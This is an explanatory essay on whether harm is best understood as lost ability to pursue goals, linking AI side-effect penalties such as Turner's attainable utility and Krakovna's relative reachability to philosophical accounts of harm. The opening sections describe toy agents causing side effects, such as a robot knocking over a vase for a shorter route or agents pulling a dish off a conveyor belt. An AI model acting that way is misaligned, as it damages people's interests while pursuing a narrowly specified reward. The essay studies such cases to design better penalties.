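# Do people judge harm by the loss of ability to pursue one's goals?

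## The claim that harm is lost ability to pursue one's goals

In AI safety research, a side effect is a change that an AI system causes but that its task did not require. In the standard example, a designer rewards a robot only for moving a box from one side of a room to the other, and a vase of water stands in the way. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a survey of open research problems, points out that the robot will probably knock the vase over, because going around it takes longer and the robot gets no reward for leaving it intact.

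Deducting points for broken vases doesn't cover the other damage the same robot could do, such as shorting out an electrical socket or damaging the walls. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which describes simple test environments for AI agents, adds scratched furniture and collisions with people. Nobody can be sure that a list of bad side effects is complete. *low impact*, an online article about AI systems meant to have little effect on the world, raises two further difficulties with such a list. Whoever compiles it has to decide which effects are bad and which things are important, and human values on these matters are intricate. The list may also fail as soon as the system becomes able to affect something new. The hope is that "have fewer side effects" will prove a simpler instruction than a list of bad ones. A solution for one job might also carry over to the next, since knocking over furniture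 is bad whether the robot is there to paint or to clean.

Designers of AI agents (systems that choose actions to earn reward) have therefore looked for a side-effect penalty, which they subtract from an agent's reward in proportion to some measure of its side effects. Unlike a ban, a penalty allows damage that is worth doing. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares the vase with an omelette. An agent can cross the room without breaking the vase if it takes slightly longer, but it cannot make an omelette without breaking eggs. A well-set penalty is larger than the small gain from the short cut but smaller than the large gain from cooking.

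The hard part is deciding what to measure. Physical change, the natural first idea, is a poor measure because every movement slightly disturbs every atom in its future, and weather amplifies small disturbances into large ones. On a crude enough count, all actions therefore have the maximum impact, and the penalty no longer favours any of them. A system that has to cure cancer while keeping the world close to how it would otherwise have been might also, as *low impact* notes, kill enough people to hold the death rate steady. Besides, some side effects are welcome. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* treats avoiding side effects as a stand-in for avoiding damage to other people's interests, which is what designers really care about. Engineers therefore need to know what people count as harm, and why.

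### Turner's answer

*Reframing Impact* (2019) is a series of illustrated essays by Alex Turner, then a graduate student at Oregon State University, who published it under the name TurnTrout. It starts from the question of why some things seem like really big deals to us. Turner answers that we judge an event by how much it changes our ability to get what we want, so we hardly care about an event that leaves this ability unchanged, even if it changes the physical world a lot. He calls this ability attainable utility, meaning how well an agent could do at a given goal from its present situation.

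Impact in this sense can be good, as when someone wins the lottery. We focus here on bad impact, and use "the option-based account of harm" to mean the view that people are harmed when they become less able to pursue goals they have or could have.

Turner argued for this claim with thought experiments. Making one paperclip matters little because you can still do nearly everything you could do before. Turning the whole planet into paperclips matters enormously because very little else remains possible, undoing it would take ages, and the energy is gone for good. Jumbling a great many stars that nobody will ever reach would be a far larger physical change, but it wouldn't matter to us. Turner's explanation is that we could do nothing with those stars in either arrangement. Kaj Sotala gave a similar example in a comment on *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (2019), one of the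 essays. Moving a pile of cash from the moon to Alpha Centauri takes nothing further from anyone, because the cash was already out of reach.

Other cases hold the event fixed and vary the person. In *Deducing Impact* (2019), Turner observes that a traffic jam is a big deal to commuters who are late and to hardly anyone else. If the sun exploded, that would matter to almost any agent on Earth, whatever its goals, but not to an alien living near a distant star. Expectations also matter, since the sun's survival would be momentous to people who had grown up expecting it to explode, but not to us. Turner also borrowed a race of pebble-lovers from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, and made them robots that care only about collections of pebbles. If all their pebbles turned into worthless obsidian, the robots would lose everything they care about, while a human would hardly care. An asteroid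 strike is bad for any robot or human standing under it, because it would kill them and leave them unable to pursue any goal.

In his last argument, he predicts that a $20,000 bonus would feel the same even to someone who had no idea what the world is made of. If our sense of impact tracked the physical state of the world, confusion about physics should disrupt that sense.

These cases count strongly against the idea that people measure harm by physical change, but they are much weaker evidence that people measure it by lost ability. People would reach the same verdicts if they judged harm simply by whether lives go worse. The jumbled stars make nobody's life worse, the jam makes late commuters miserable, and the asteroid kills people.

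Turner did not collect data either. He tried the essays on friends, reported that the intuitions had worked for the twenty or so people who saw the first part, and conceded that some conclusions might hold only for people like him. Yet at the end of the series he was 95 percent confident that his theory describes how people feel impacted. His own reactions and those of a small, friendly audience are weak evidence for that much confidence, and some readers reacted differently. One imagined the destruction of an unreachable alien planet whose joys and sufferings exactly cancel out by our standards. The reader felt that something big had happened even though nobody's prospects had changed. Turner did not. Another reader, Rafael Harth, suspected that no one could quantify impact properly without a formal account of conscious experience, which the theory leaves out.

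Daniel Filan, another AI researcher, questioned the method. He would have started with situations in which an AI system might do something undesirably drastic and looked for what they have in common, "rather than doing analytic philosophy on what the English word 'impact' means". Turner, replying as TurnTrout, said he had chosen his route mostly for exposition, because the intuitions were clear-cut and led to the behaviour designers want. He would have taken a different route if the intuitions had been misleading. His reply makes the psychology relevant to the engineering, but only to a degree, since a penalty could still prevent accidents even if the theory of human judgment behind it were false.

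In 2021, as host of the podcast AXRP, Filan raised a different objection. A broken vase seems bad because its owner can no longer put it on the table, but Turner's penalty measures what the *robot* can still achieve. Turner answered that the robot's abilities are much easier to specify, and that he did not know how to quantify a person's possible actions. He also thought that the robot's abilities were connected to people's, because if people can still correct the robot, and it can still do the right thing once corrected, that limits how much they can lose. He acknowledged that the two don't match exactly, since a robot might be able to drink more coffee per minute than its owner.

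### Options, goals, welfare and baselines

An option is something a person could do or bring about if they chose to. The owner of an intact vase has the option of filling it with tulips even if it has stood empty for years. A goal is an outcome a person wants and can try to bring about. Welfare, or well-being, is how well a life goes for the person living it.

Goals and welfare often coincide, so they are easy to confuse. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a set of notes on decision theory, defines the utility of an outcome as how much an agent wants it, and does not assume that people ultimately want only their own pleasure or well-being. For example, a mother who knowingly takes on hardships gets what she wants, though her own life may be harder for it.

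The main rival to Turner's view is the welfare account of harm: people suffer harm when their lives go worse, whatever happens to their options. (Philosophers who write about capabilities take a neighbouring position to the option-based one, counting only the freedoms a person has reason to value.)

Both accounts need a baseline, a state of affairs to compare an outcome with when deciding whether anyone was harmed or anything changed. A rescuer who breaks a swimmer's arm while dragging her out of the sea leaves her worse off than she was that morning but far better off than she would have been without him. The choice of baseline also affects how machines behave. Krakovna and colleagues built a toy sushi restaurant in which a dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. Agents whose penalty used the starting state as its baseline took the dish off the belt, because the customer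 eating it would have been an irreversible change.

Turner's claim can't be tested if "goal" is read too broadly. When a reader worried that the claim might be a tautology, Turner agreed that it was; his point was that earlier work on side effects had overlooked it. One of his examples is the news that people are being tortured on a faraway planet. He explains that this feels like a very big deal to us because we want there to be less suffering. But if "getting what I want" covers every state of the world a person would prefer, including being free of pain at this moment, then every harm is a lost ability by definition. To be testable, the claim needs a stricter reading, in which pain counts as lost ability only so far as it stops someone from doing or pursuing things.

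### Three questions in one

Even on the strict reading, "harm is lost ability to pursue one's goals" could answer three separate questions.

The claim might be about which events people call harm. Many would say that a thief harmed a man by emptying a savings account he had forgotten about, though the man feels nothing. The claim might instead be about what makes victims feel harmed. An insult in front of colleagues can hurt for weeks without taking away any of the victim's options. Or it might be about what makes one harm seem worse than another. The answers could differ, since people could call something a harm because it makes a life go worse and still rank harms by how much each one reduces the victim's ability to pursue goals.

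Turner's phrase "big deal" covers both feeling and degree, and he described the theory as being about why people find things impactful. Filan, in his complaint about the English word, treats the theory as one of meaning. For designers of penalties, degree probably matters most, because a penalty is a number. Krakovna and colleagues criticise an older kind of measure for ignoring degree. It checks only whether the agent can still get back to the baseline, so the penalty is the same for one broken vase as for a hundred, and an agent that has broken one has no reason to avoid breaking the rest.

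### Four cases that separate the accounts

Ordinary accidents usually involve both lost options and lost welfare, so they cannot show which one people judge harm by. When a vase breaks, for example, its owner can no longer use it and is also upset. Telling the two apart requires cases that involve mostly one kind of loss.

A person can lose an option without feeling the loss. A man means to visit his brother abroad some day, but a clerk's error cancels his passport. He never finds out, and he never gets round to the trip, which he would not have made anyway. For years he could not have pursued his goal, yet his life goes exactly as it would have without the error.

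A person can suffer without any lasting loss of options. For example, a patient who would otherwise have been asleep spends a night in agony because a nurse set up a drip wrongly. By morning the pain has gone, with no after-effects, and he can do everything he could the day before.

The passport example also covers the loss of options a person never wanted. In this version, the clerk cancels the passport of a woman who doesn't want to go abroad. The clerk tells her about the cancellation, so she knows what she has lost, but she doesn't care.

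Cases where a person loses options and then adopts new goals are the most complicated. In Sotala's example, a disability forces an athlete to retire from sport, which is a fundamental part of her life. She eventually comes to see herself differently and to care about other things.

| Kind of case | Option-based account | Welfare account |
|---|---|---|
| Options lost with no felt loss (the unused passport) | Harm | No harm: the life goes no worse |
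| Suffering with no lasting loss of options (the night of agony) | Little or no harm | Harm, in proportion to the suffering |
| Loss of options the person never wanted (the unwanted passport) | No harm if only present goals count; harm if possible goals count too | No harm, unless her life later goes worse for it |
| Lost options followed by new goals (the athlete) | Lasting harm by her old goals; perhaps little by her new ones | Harm while her life goes worse; it stops growing if she recovers fully |

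The night of agony is the clearest test of the option-based account, and the case where it looks weakest. The patient could do very little during those hours, as a defender can point out, but a sedative would have left him just as unable to act, and it is hard to believe that the two nights are equally bad.

The case of the unwanted passport separates two versions of the option-based account: one counts the goals people have, and the other counts the goals they might have had. Turner's informal statements are about what people want, but his original penalty used randomly generated goals that nobody needs to hold, so it can give an option no one cares about as much weight as one that someone treasures. If people don't mind losing options they never wanted, that would be evidence against the penalty as a model of human judgment, but not against the version that counts only people's present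 goals.

The athlete's case raises the same difficulty over time. Judged by the goals she had on the day of her injury, she has lost something that no later contentment gives back, but by the goals she has ten years later, she may have most of what she needs. Sotala suggested resolving this by looking at the more basic values behind her ambition to compete, such as feeling competent instead of useless, which survive the injury and can be satisfied in other ways. On this view, her deepest goals never changed, only how she pursues them. But Sotala also held that at that level people pursue a feeling and not a state of the world. If he is right, then in her case at least, defining harm by lost abilities comes very close to defining it by how life feels.

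## Harm as lost welfare and as deprivation

The usual baseline for the welfare account is the life the person would have had if the event had not happened. This choice gives the counterfactual comparative account of harm. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, states it roughly like this: an event harms a person overall if and only if, in the closest possible world without the event, that person is better off than the event actually leaves them. A possible world is a complete way things could have gone, and the closest one departs least from what really happened. As a sum:

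harm = lifetime welfare without the event − lifetime welfare with it

An event harms a person if their lifetime welfare would have been higher without it, and benefits them if it would have been lower. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002), Hilda dies painlessly at 25. Had she lived, she would have prospered for another 25 years and then suffered for five. Suppose her first 25 years were worth 6 units of welfare each, the good years ahead would have been worth 8 each, and the bad ones −4 each. Her lifetime total is 150, but it would have been 150 + 200 − 20 = 330 had she lived, so dying at 25 harms her by 180 units.

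In a second version, if she lived, she would have 25 miserable years worth −3 each, then five decent years worth 5 each. Her total would be 150 − 75 + 25 = 100 instead of 150, so dying benefits her by 50.

Something can harm a person in one respect, which philosophers call *pro tanto* harm, without harming her overall. A dentist's drill hurts, and for a few minutes the patient is worse off than if she had stayed at home, but the filling spares her months of toothache. If harm is lost welfare, losing an option matters only if it lowers her welfare.

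### When something worse would have happened anyway

The best-known difficulty for this account is preemption, in which one cause does the damage just before another would have done the same or worse. The philosopher Ben Bradley imagines Batman dying of a heart attack moments before a flaming cannonball would have killed him. Batman would have died anyway, so the counterfactual comparative account implies that the heart attack did him no harm, which sounds wrong.

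Hanna accepts the verdict and tries to make it more plausible. The heart attack is a *pro tanto* harm because it hurts and because it belongs to a group of events that together deprive Batman of his future. It isn't an overall harm, and if Batman knew about the cannonball, he would have little reason to care which of the two killed him, unless one was more painful. This seems reasonable in the case of the heart attack.

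The simple comparison is much harder to accept when the second cause is the same person. In a case by Alastair Norcross, the basketball coach Bobby Knight, known for his temper, chokes a philosopher who has annoyed him. Knight has been taking anger-management classes, and without them he would have torn the philosopher limb from limb. The simple comparison implies that the choking benefited the philosopher.

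Hanna's answer depends on whether Knight acts freely. If Knight can't control himself, and choking is the only way he can stop himself from doing worse, then perhaps he benefits his victim. But if he acts freely, he could have refrained from hurting anyone. For free acts, Hanna therefore changes the comparison to the closest world where the agent doesn't freely perform an act *of that type*, where the type is determined by the agent's most fundamental intention. Knight's is to hurt the philosopher. In the closest world where he doesn't freely perform an act of that type, the philosopher goes home unharmed, so the choking was a harm.

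The repair depends on what Knight would have done with a different intention. In *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, Immerman supposes that Knight also has the delusion that hitting people with a baseball bat improves their character. If Knight had not been trying to hurt the philosopher, he would have tried to help him with the bat, and the injuries would have been worse, so the choking is again harmless on Hanna's test.

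Immerman proposes a plainer baseline, on which you harm someone if and only if you leave them worse off than if you had done nothing at all. On this view, Knight harmed the philosopher because he could have left him in peace, whatever else he had in mind. Someone who dislocates a pedestrian's shoulder while pulling her out of the path of a drunk driver does not harm her, since doing nothing would have left her dead. The baseline also avoids a problem with the simple comparison, which implies that you harm a sad friend by cheering her up with kind words if you would otherwise have taken her out for a meal she would have enjoyed even more.

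The baseline does nothing for Batman's heart attack, because a heart attack that did nothing would have left him to the cannonball.

Johansson and Risberg, in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, think the problem is defining harm by a counterfactual at all. They note that a stock market crash can damage an economy even if an equally damaging event would otherwise have happened. They also describe a being, omniscient by nature, whose belief that Robin is in pain is caused by his pain. The being would have lacked that belief only if Robin had not been in pain, so Robin would have been better off had the belief not occurred. The counterfactual account therefore implies that the belief harms him, which is absurd. They propose instead that to harm someone is to affect their well-being adversely, and they do not define "adversely affect" further.

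This analysis gets the cases right, but mostly because we use our sense of harm to decide what counts as an adverse effect. Johansson and Risberg admit that it may be less illuminating than its rivals. It is also of little help in calculating a harm.

### Gifts that never arrive

Omissions are also a problem for the view that harming someone means making them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Suppose Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, who would have loved them, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. If Batman would otherwise have handed them over, Robin is worse off than he would have been, so on this view Batman harmed him by changing his mind. Bradley objects that failing to benefit people isn't harming them.

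Hanna accepts that if the Joker harmed Robin, Batman did too, though only slightly. The Joker could have harmed Robin only by getting Batman to change his mind, and both men's actions had exactly the same effect on Robin. Hanna suspects that we resist this conclusion because we moralise harm, meaning that we more readily call an act harmful when we think it wrong or badly meant. The account also doesn't imply that not giving someone a present is always harmful. If Batman considers giving Robin the Batmobile and decides against it, the closest world without that decision may be one where he never had the idea, and Robin wouldn't get the car in that world either.

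On Immerman's baseline, Batman does no harm, since Robin ends up as he would have if Batman had done nothing. By the same reasoning, Bob doesn't harm the dog he adopts and neglects. Immerman accepts this and replies that a failure to benefit can be far worse than a harm, as when someone walks past a drowning child. He can therefore still condemn Bob's neglect, but he departs from the ordinary use of "harm", because most people would surely say that a starved dog had come to harm. Johansson and Risberg consider the golf clubs case unclear and would leave it that way.

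Norcross argues, more radically, that there is no single right baseline. On his view, an act harms someone if it leaves them worse off than the "appropriate alternative" would have, and which alternative is appropriate depends on the conversation. Eggleston (2025), in *Some Acts Really Harm*, recounts Norcross's example of a father whose will leaves his son half the estate. Without a will the son would have inherited everything, but he has been a bad son and deserves nothing. When people are discussing his plans to invest the whole estate, it may be true to say that the will harmed him, but when they are discussing how he treated his father, it may be true to say that it benefited him.

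Norcross's main counterexample to using inaction as the baseline for harm involves a row of buttons numbered 0 to 99. If nobody presses one, a victim will suffer excruciating agony. Button 99 makes the agony very slightly milder, each lower number makes it milder still, and 0 prevents it altogether. A passer-by presses 99. Norcross thinks she obviously harms the victim, though he is better off than if she had done nothing or had never been there.

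Eggleston disagrees. He argues that pressing 99 is a monstrous choice but still gives the victim a tiny benefit, and that we can condemn the woman without calling her act a harm. In his reverse case, Vincent is about to enjoy extreme pleasure, and Angela presses a button that takes away a little of it when she could have taken all of it. He thinks it would be odd to say that she benefits Vincent because she could have done worse. Eggleston also objects that, if Norcross is right, someone could truthfully say, "Yesterday I called the act a harm, and that was true, but it was not a harm."

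Eggleston himself says this is mostly a clash of intuitions. His position seems stronger as a view about harm itself, though Norcross may still be describing how people talk about it. Hanna's point about moralising would explain why button 99 seems so harmful.

None of this favours defining harm as lost welfare over defining it as lost options, because any account that compares what happened with what would have happened faces the same cases. Suppose a clerk wrongly cancels a passport an hour before a house fire would have destroyed it. It is unclear whether the clerk took away an option. Formal definitions of harm for AI systems have to deal with such cases too.

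### Losses nobody feels

Death is the hardest case for any account that ties harm to how well a person's life goes, because the victim is no longer alive to be badly off. The Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us, because everything good or bad lies in sensation and the dead have none.

Nagel (1970), in *Death*, argued that if death is bad, it is bad because it takes away the life the person would otherwise have gone on living. Most later writers build on this reply, known as the deprivation account. It doesn't treat being dead as an unpleasant condition, which Shakespeare would have endured for longer than Proust. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares death to being sedated just before a joyous occasion, when the person feels nothing unpleasant but still misses the occasion.

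Nagel goes further and argues against the saying that what you don't know can't hurt you. The saying implies that a man whose friends betray him and mock him behind his back suffers no misfortune if he never finds out. Nagel thinks discovering a betrayal makes us unhappy because being betrayed is bad, whereas defenders of the saying can answer that betrayal is bad because discovering it hurts. On Nagel's view, the unhappiness would make no sense if being betrayed weren't bad.

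In Nagel's most striking case, a brain injury reduces an intelligent adult to the mental condition of a contented infant. A custodian meets his few needs, and he has no worries. Most people would think something terrible had happened to him, even though there is nothing pitiable in itself about a contented infant, and he was in much the same state at three months old. According to Nagel, this is because we are comparing him with the person he was and the person he could be now.

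The case is a strong objection to the view that only feelings matter, but it doesn't show whether the man's misfortune lies in the life or the abilities he lost, because he lost both in the injury.

Followers of Epicurus can also ask *when* death harms anyone. While Hilda is alive she hasn't died, and once she has died she no longer exists. George Pitcher suggests that the harm occurs before death, while she still has the desires that her death will thwart. Others place it at the moment of death, or in a period without precise boundaries. Neil Feit and Bradley place it in the years she would have enjoyed.

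That last answer seems to require that dead people have a level of welfare. Northcott (2015), in *Harm and Causation*, sets it at zero and cites the expression "better off dead". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counters that a corpse, like a block of concrete, has no welfare level, not even zero.

It seems simplest to say that the harm needs no date. Hilda's 330 units are more than her 150, and because this is a fact about two possible lives, it doesn't have to become true at a particular time. Nagel makes the point in a footnote by asking "But when?" of the fact that Abraham Lincoln was taller than Louis XIV.

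### Is it worst to die first?

If the harm of death is the good life it takes away, the earliest deaths should be the worst, because they take the most. McMahan, in *Early Death and Later Suffering*, finds this very hard to believe. He thinks we begin to exist when the fetal brain becomes capable of consciousness, probably towards 28 weeks after conception. On the plain deprivation account, a fetus that dies at 28 weeks suffers a greater misfortune than a teenager who dies.

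The issue has practical consequences. Millum notes that the standard measures of population health, which help policy-makers decide how to spend money on care and research, have the plain comparison built into them. According to McMahan, the Global Burden of Disease study uses it and counts lives from birth, which implies that saving a certain number of very premature babies should come before saving a larger number of ten-year-olds. He calls this "a terrible mistake". (Whether laypeople agree with him about deaths at different ages is a question for experiments.)

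McMahan's remedy is to discount the lost future by how strongly the individual is tied to it. The idea comes from Derek Parfit, who argued that what makes it rational to care about your own future in a special way is not the bare fact that the future person will be you. It is the psychological relations between you now and that person, such as memories, intentions and lasting traits of character. Identity is all or nothing, but these relations come in degrees. How bad a death is then depends on two things:

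- how much good life the individual loses
- how strong the ties would have been between the individual at the time of death and the same individual when those good things came along

McMahan gives no formula, but multiplying the good years lost by the strength of the victim's tie to them, on a scale from 0 to 1, illustrates the effect. A late fetus that loses 80 years with a tie of 0.02 scores 1.6, a ten-year-old who loses 70 years with an average tie of 0.5 scores 35, and a twenty-year-old who loses 60 years with a tie of 0.8 scores 48. After that the score tends to fall, because fewer years remain to lose. The values for the ties are invented, and others would put the peak at a different age.

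One worry about this view is that it makes injuring a fetus trivial, because the fetus has so little stake in its future. In *The Time-Relative Account of Interests*, McMahan answers that an injured fetus may grow into a person with strong interests that the injury frustrates, whereas a fetus that dies never acquires them. He now thinks this explains only some cases.

The philosopher John Broome raised another objection, that a person's interests at different ages can conflict. At 30, you might have reason to prevent yourself from refusing a painful treatment at 90, even though refusing it will be rational then. McMahan accepts this and doesn't find it strange. Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist who signs away his future inheritance because he expects to grow selfish, and many readers have thought him perfectly rational.

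The same choice about early death arises for the option-based account. A newborn has almost no goals, so it loses very little by dying if only present goals count, but at least as much as anyone if possible goals count too. Judging the teenager's death to be worse than the newborn's is therefore evidence against the plain deprivation account and against counting every possible goal equally, but it doesn't show whether people care about welfare or about options.

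### Would have, not could have

The two accounts differ on options that people don't use. Deprivation covers only the goods a person *would* have had, so it excludes many that they *could* have had.

A clerk cancels a man's passport by mistake, but the man would never have made the trip to see his brother. If his lifetime welfare is 300 with or without the error, the harm, measured as lost welfare, is zero. If instead there was a one in ten chance, at the time of the error, that he would go, and the visit would have been worth 5 units, his expected loss was half a unit. That figure measures risk, because in hindsight he lost either the whole visit or nothing, depending on whether he would have gone.

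Even Northcott, who lets the alternative used for comparison vary with context, requires that it would actually have led to something better. A valid passport left in a drawer does not meet this requirement, because it would not have led to a visit.

The same reasoning applies to a cinema owner who chains the fire exit shut on a night when there is no fire. He puts the audience in serious danger but deprives them of nothing they would have had. On the option-based account, he does deprive them of something, because for two hours they can't get out that way. People would certainly be angry with him, but it is less clear whether they would be angry about a harm or about a risk of harm. A defender of the welfare account will say it is the risk.

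Nagel sometimes sounds closer to the option-based side. He writes that good and evil befall a man partly because he has "possibilities which may or may not be realized". But he also says we need some limit on how possible a possibility must be before missing it is a misfortune. Blindness, for example, is no misfortune for a mole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the case of someone who isn't a genius. His life would be much better if he were, yet it seems strange to say that his ordinary intelligence harms him. An option-based account also needs a limit, because otherwise it would imply that people are harmed by everything they can't do.

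On the welfare account, options matter because of their effects on welfare, and those effects can be large. People who lose many options usually lose some they would have used, and knowing that an option is gone can itself be upsetting.

### What welfare is

The numbers so far represent welfare, which has not yet been defined. The counterfactual comparison works with any theory of welfare, but its results for lost options depend on the theory. There are three standard theories.

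**Hedonism** holds that only pleasure is good for us in itself, and only pain is bad. The night of agony is therefore clearly a harm. A hedonist can agree that death is a harm too, since Hilda misses the pleasures of 25 good years. But neither a betrayal nor the loss of an unused passport harms someone if it never affects how he feels.

On the **desire-satisfaction** view, it is good for us to get what we want and bad for us when our desires fail, whether or not we notice. The betrayed man presumably wanted loyal friends, so he is worse off. Whether the passport error harmed the passport's owner depends on what he wanted. If he wanted only to see his brother, the error changed nothing, because he was never going to go. If he also wanted to be *able* to go, the error thwarted that desire for years. The woman who wanted neither to travel nor to be able to travel loses nothing.

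This theory comes closest to Turner's talk of getting what we want, but it differs from his claim about ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a parent who wants her child to be happy, though the child has gone so far away that the two can never interact again. If the child is happy, the parent's desire is satisfied. If the child becomes miserable, the parent's desire is not satisfied, so on this theory her own life goes worse, even though she can still do everything she could do before.

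**Objective list theories** hold that some things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. The lists commonly include friendship, knowledge and achievement. Nagel suggests that perception, desire, activity and thought are also such goods, so widely shared that they make up human life. This helps to explain how the man with the mind of a contented infant has been harmed. He may have as much pleasure as before and has few desires left to frustrate, but he has lost most of his capacity for thought.

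Some philosophers put freedom or autonomy on the list too, which changes the result in the passport case. If being free to travel is worth 2 units over a lifetime, the owner has 298 with the clerk's error and would have had 300 without it. The welfare account then also counts the loss of an option he would never have used as a harm. It can count the woman's loss as a harm too, though she doesn't care about it.

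The accounts still disagree about the night of agony, because an objective list that includes freedom will normally include freedom from pain separately. An objective list would match the option-based account only if the ability to pursue goals were the only item on it.

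## Harm as lost interests, opportunities and capabilities

A theory of harm can compare someone's life with the life they would otherwise have had. *What is Harming?*, an essay on theories of harm, points out that a complete theory must also specify what aspect of a person or a life a harmful act interferes with. One candidate is welfare, but some philosophers have chosen people's interests, opportunities, will or real freedoms, and their accounts are much closer to Turner's.

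### Feinberg on interests

The American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg wanted to work out which acts a state may rightly make criminal. Almost everyone agrees that preventing harm to others is a good reason for a criminal law, so the answer depends heavily on what counts as harm. In *Harm and Self-Interest*, Feinberg starts from the usual legal analysis, which says that to harm someone is to invade (block or thwart) one of their interests. People have an interest in something when they have a stake in it, meaning they stand to gain or lose depending on how it turns out. He concedes that this is circular, because you would probably need to know what an interest is before you could know what it is to gain or lose, but he thinks the word "stake" still makes the idea clearer.

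Feinberg uses the term "ulterior interests" for those that rest on a person's stable, long-range aims, such as raising a family or producing a book. Welfare interests concern what a person needs whatever those aims are, such as health and enough money. *Harm to Others* (1984), as quoted in the online encyclopedia EncycloReader, also lists the normal functioning of one's body, emotional stability, friendship, a tolerable environment and some freedom from interference as welfare interests.

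Welfare interests are the part of Feinberg's theory closest to the option-based account. A novelist and a mountaineer want different things, but serious illness hinders both, just as an exploding sun would be bad for almost every agent on Earth. Feinberg also thinks people have an interest in their health even if they don't want to be healthy, whereas they have a stake in their ulterior aims only because they want to achieve them. His account therefore covers both the goals people have and, through welfare interests, goals they might have.

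Even a strong want isn't enough to create an interest. A football fan with no money on the match may be desperate for his team to win. If it loses, he is disappointed but not harmed. An ulterior interest requires a deep-rooted, stable want that the person can reasonably hope to fulfil and can do something about. This makes an interest more like a goal than like a desire in the desire-satisfaction theory of welfare, which counts even wants that a person can do nothing about.

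People can also have an ulterior interest in someone else's life. According to Feinberg, anyone who maims a child also harms the child's loving parents, whereas a passer-by who feels sorry for the child is somewhat unhappy but not harmed.

Feinberg's *Harm to Self* (1986) sums up his earlier volumes, which distinguish harm from unpleasant experiences such as hurt and offence, and defend a second principle that lets the state forbid some offensive conduct even though it harms nobody. He asks readers to imagine a bus ride on which they have to watch other passengers behave repulsively. The readers lose nothing they have a stake in, but the experience may be so unpleasant that they could rightly demand protection from it. The strength of their case depends partly on how intense and lasting the disgust is, and on how easily they could have avoided it.

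Feinberg thinks bad experiences matter, but he classifies them separately from harm because he is writing principles for legislators. For the same reason, he counts a setback as "harm" only if it also violates someone's rights, which excludes losses the victim agreed to. His classification is therefore weak evidence about how people ordinarily use the word.

### Raz on prospects

Joseph Raz, another philosopher of law, argued that depriving people of opportunities, or of the ability to use them, harms them because it leaves them less able to shape their own lives. *Freedom and Autonomy* (1986), a chapter of his book *The Morality of Freedom*, bases the harm principle on the ideal of autonomy, which for Raz means being part author of one's own life.

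Raz applies this to ordinary injuries. Theft harms the owner because she could have used or sold the property, and a broken leg harms her because she can no longer do things she may want to do. Wrecking someone's existing project or relationship is also a harm, even if she has plenty of other options. Raz understands harm in terms of a person's future, so to harm a person is "to diminish his prospects, to affect adversely his possibilities".

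That is very close to Turner's claim, but Raz doesn't think that all possibilities are worth having. He imagines a man who has fallen into a pit and will spend the rest of his life there, with enough food to live on. The man can choose whether to eat now or later and whether to scratch his left ear, but his choices are all trivial, so he isn't autonomous. Raz also thinks variety matters. A choice among hundreds of identical houses in identical surroundings is hardly a choice compared with one between a flat in town and a house in the suburbs.

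Raz also holds that people lose nothing of value when a bad option disappears. Penner quotes him in *Taking Raz Seriously*: "Autonomy is valuable only if exercised in pursuit of the good". Wall disagrees in *Autonomy and Options*, arguing that some people may need access to options that are immoral in some respects to have an adequate range. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* also concludes that Raz's claim is too strong. The case of a gambler who has given up betting suggests why. If every betting shop in the country closes, he still doesn't bet, but that is no longer much of an achievement.

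Raz's baseline is also unusual. On his account, you can harm people by leaving them worse off than they were *or than they are entitled to be*. A government that owes its citizens an adequate range of options and doesn't provide one therefore harms them, even though it takes nothing away. Tahzib explains in *What is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle* that harm then can't help us work out what rights people have, because we need to know their rights before we can judge whether anyone has harmed them. For the same reason, nobody could measure harm in Raz's sense without first settling what people are owed.

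### Shiffrin on the will

The philosopher Seana Shiffrin defines harm without a baseline. In *Harm and Its Moral Significance* (2012), she objects that the standard accounts treat harm and benefit as two directions on a single scale, although they seem very different morally. A surgeon may break an unconscious patient's arm if that is the only way to save her from something worse, but not to give a healthy patient some great advantage she never asked for. If harm and benefit differed only in direction, it would be hard to explain why the large gain doesn't justify the small loss.

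She proposes instead that a harm is a condition so foreign to a person that it creates a severe gulf between that condition and the person's will. Teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare suggest this may mean that harms prevent us from getting what we want or from exercising our agency as we want. That reading makes her view a lot like Turner's, but she wouldn't accept all of it, because she says many of our preferences can go unfulfilled without making our lives foreign to us. Losing a competition you chose to enter is usually no harm either, because the risk of losing was part of what you chose.

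Pain is a harm on this account because it forces something noxious and alien into a person's consciousness. Death is the extreme case because it removes any ability to exert one's will. The same condition can be a harm in one place but not in another. Shiffrin mentions nineteenth-century Martha's Vineyard, where both hearing and deaf people used sign language, so deafness may have been a much smaller harm than elsewhere, or no harm at all.

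Michael Rabenberg (2015), in an article also called *Harm*, offers counterexamples to the view that harm is interference with a person's will. If someone breaks your arm while you are unconscious and restores it before you wake, he has harmed you without interfering with your will. A defender can answer that you would have objected if you could, so Rabenberg adds the case of Bob, who is so severely depressed that he has no wishes, not even ones he would express if asked. Breaking Bob's arm surely still harms him. Conversely, a parent who orders a child to stop playing in the mud interferes with the child's will but does no harm.

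The muddy child doesn't seem much of a problem for Shiffrin's account, which requires a *severe* gulf, because a child's annoyance falls well short of one. Bob is a harder case. The option-based account can handle him if it counts possible goals, since a broken arm leaves him less able to do things he might come to want. If it counts only present goals, it fails in the same way as Shiffrin's account.

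Shiffrin and Rabenberg also disagree about a billionaire who loses a thousand dollars. Shiffrin thinks the loss isn't a harm, while Rabenberg thinks it is, though not a severe one. Turner's view would explain why it hardly matters who is right, because the billionaire can still do practically everything she could do before.

### Sen and Nussbaum on capabilities

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen separates two ways of judging how well people are doing. One is by their functionings, the things they actually are or do, such as being well nourished or taking part in the life of a community. The other is by their capabilities, their real freedom to achieve those functionings. Sen illustrates the difference with two people who have not eaten for a week, one because she is fasting and the other because there is no food. They are equally undernourished, but only the one who is fasting could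 eat. Sen adds that having the option to eat is part of what makes going without food fasting.

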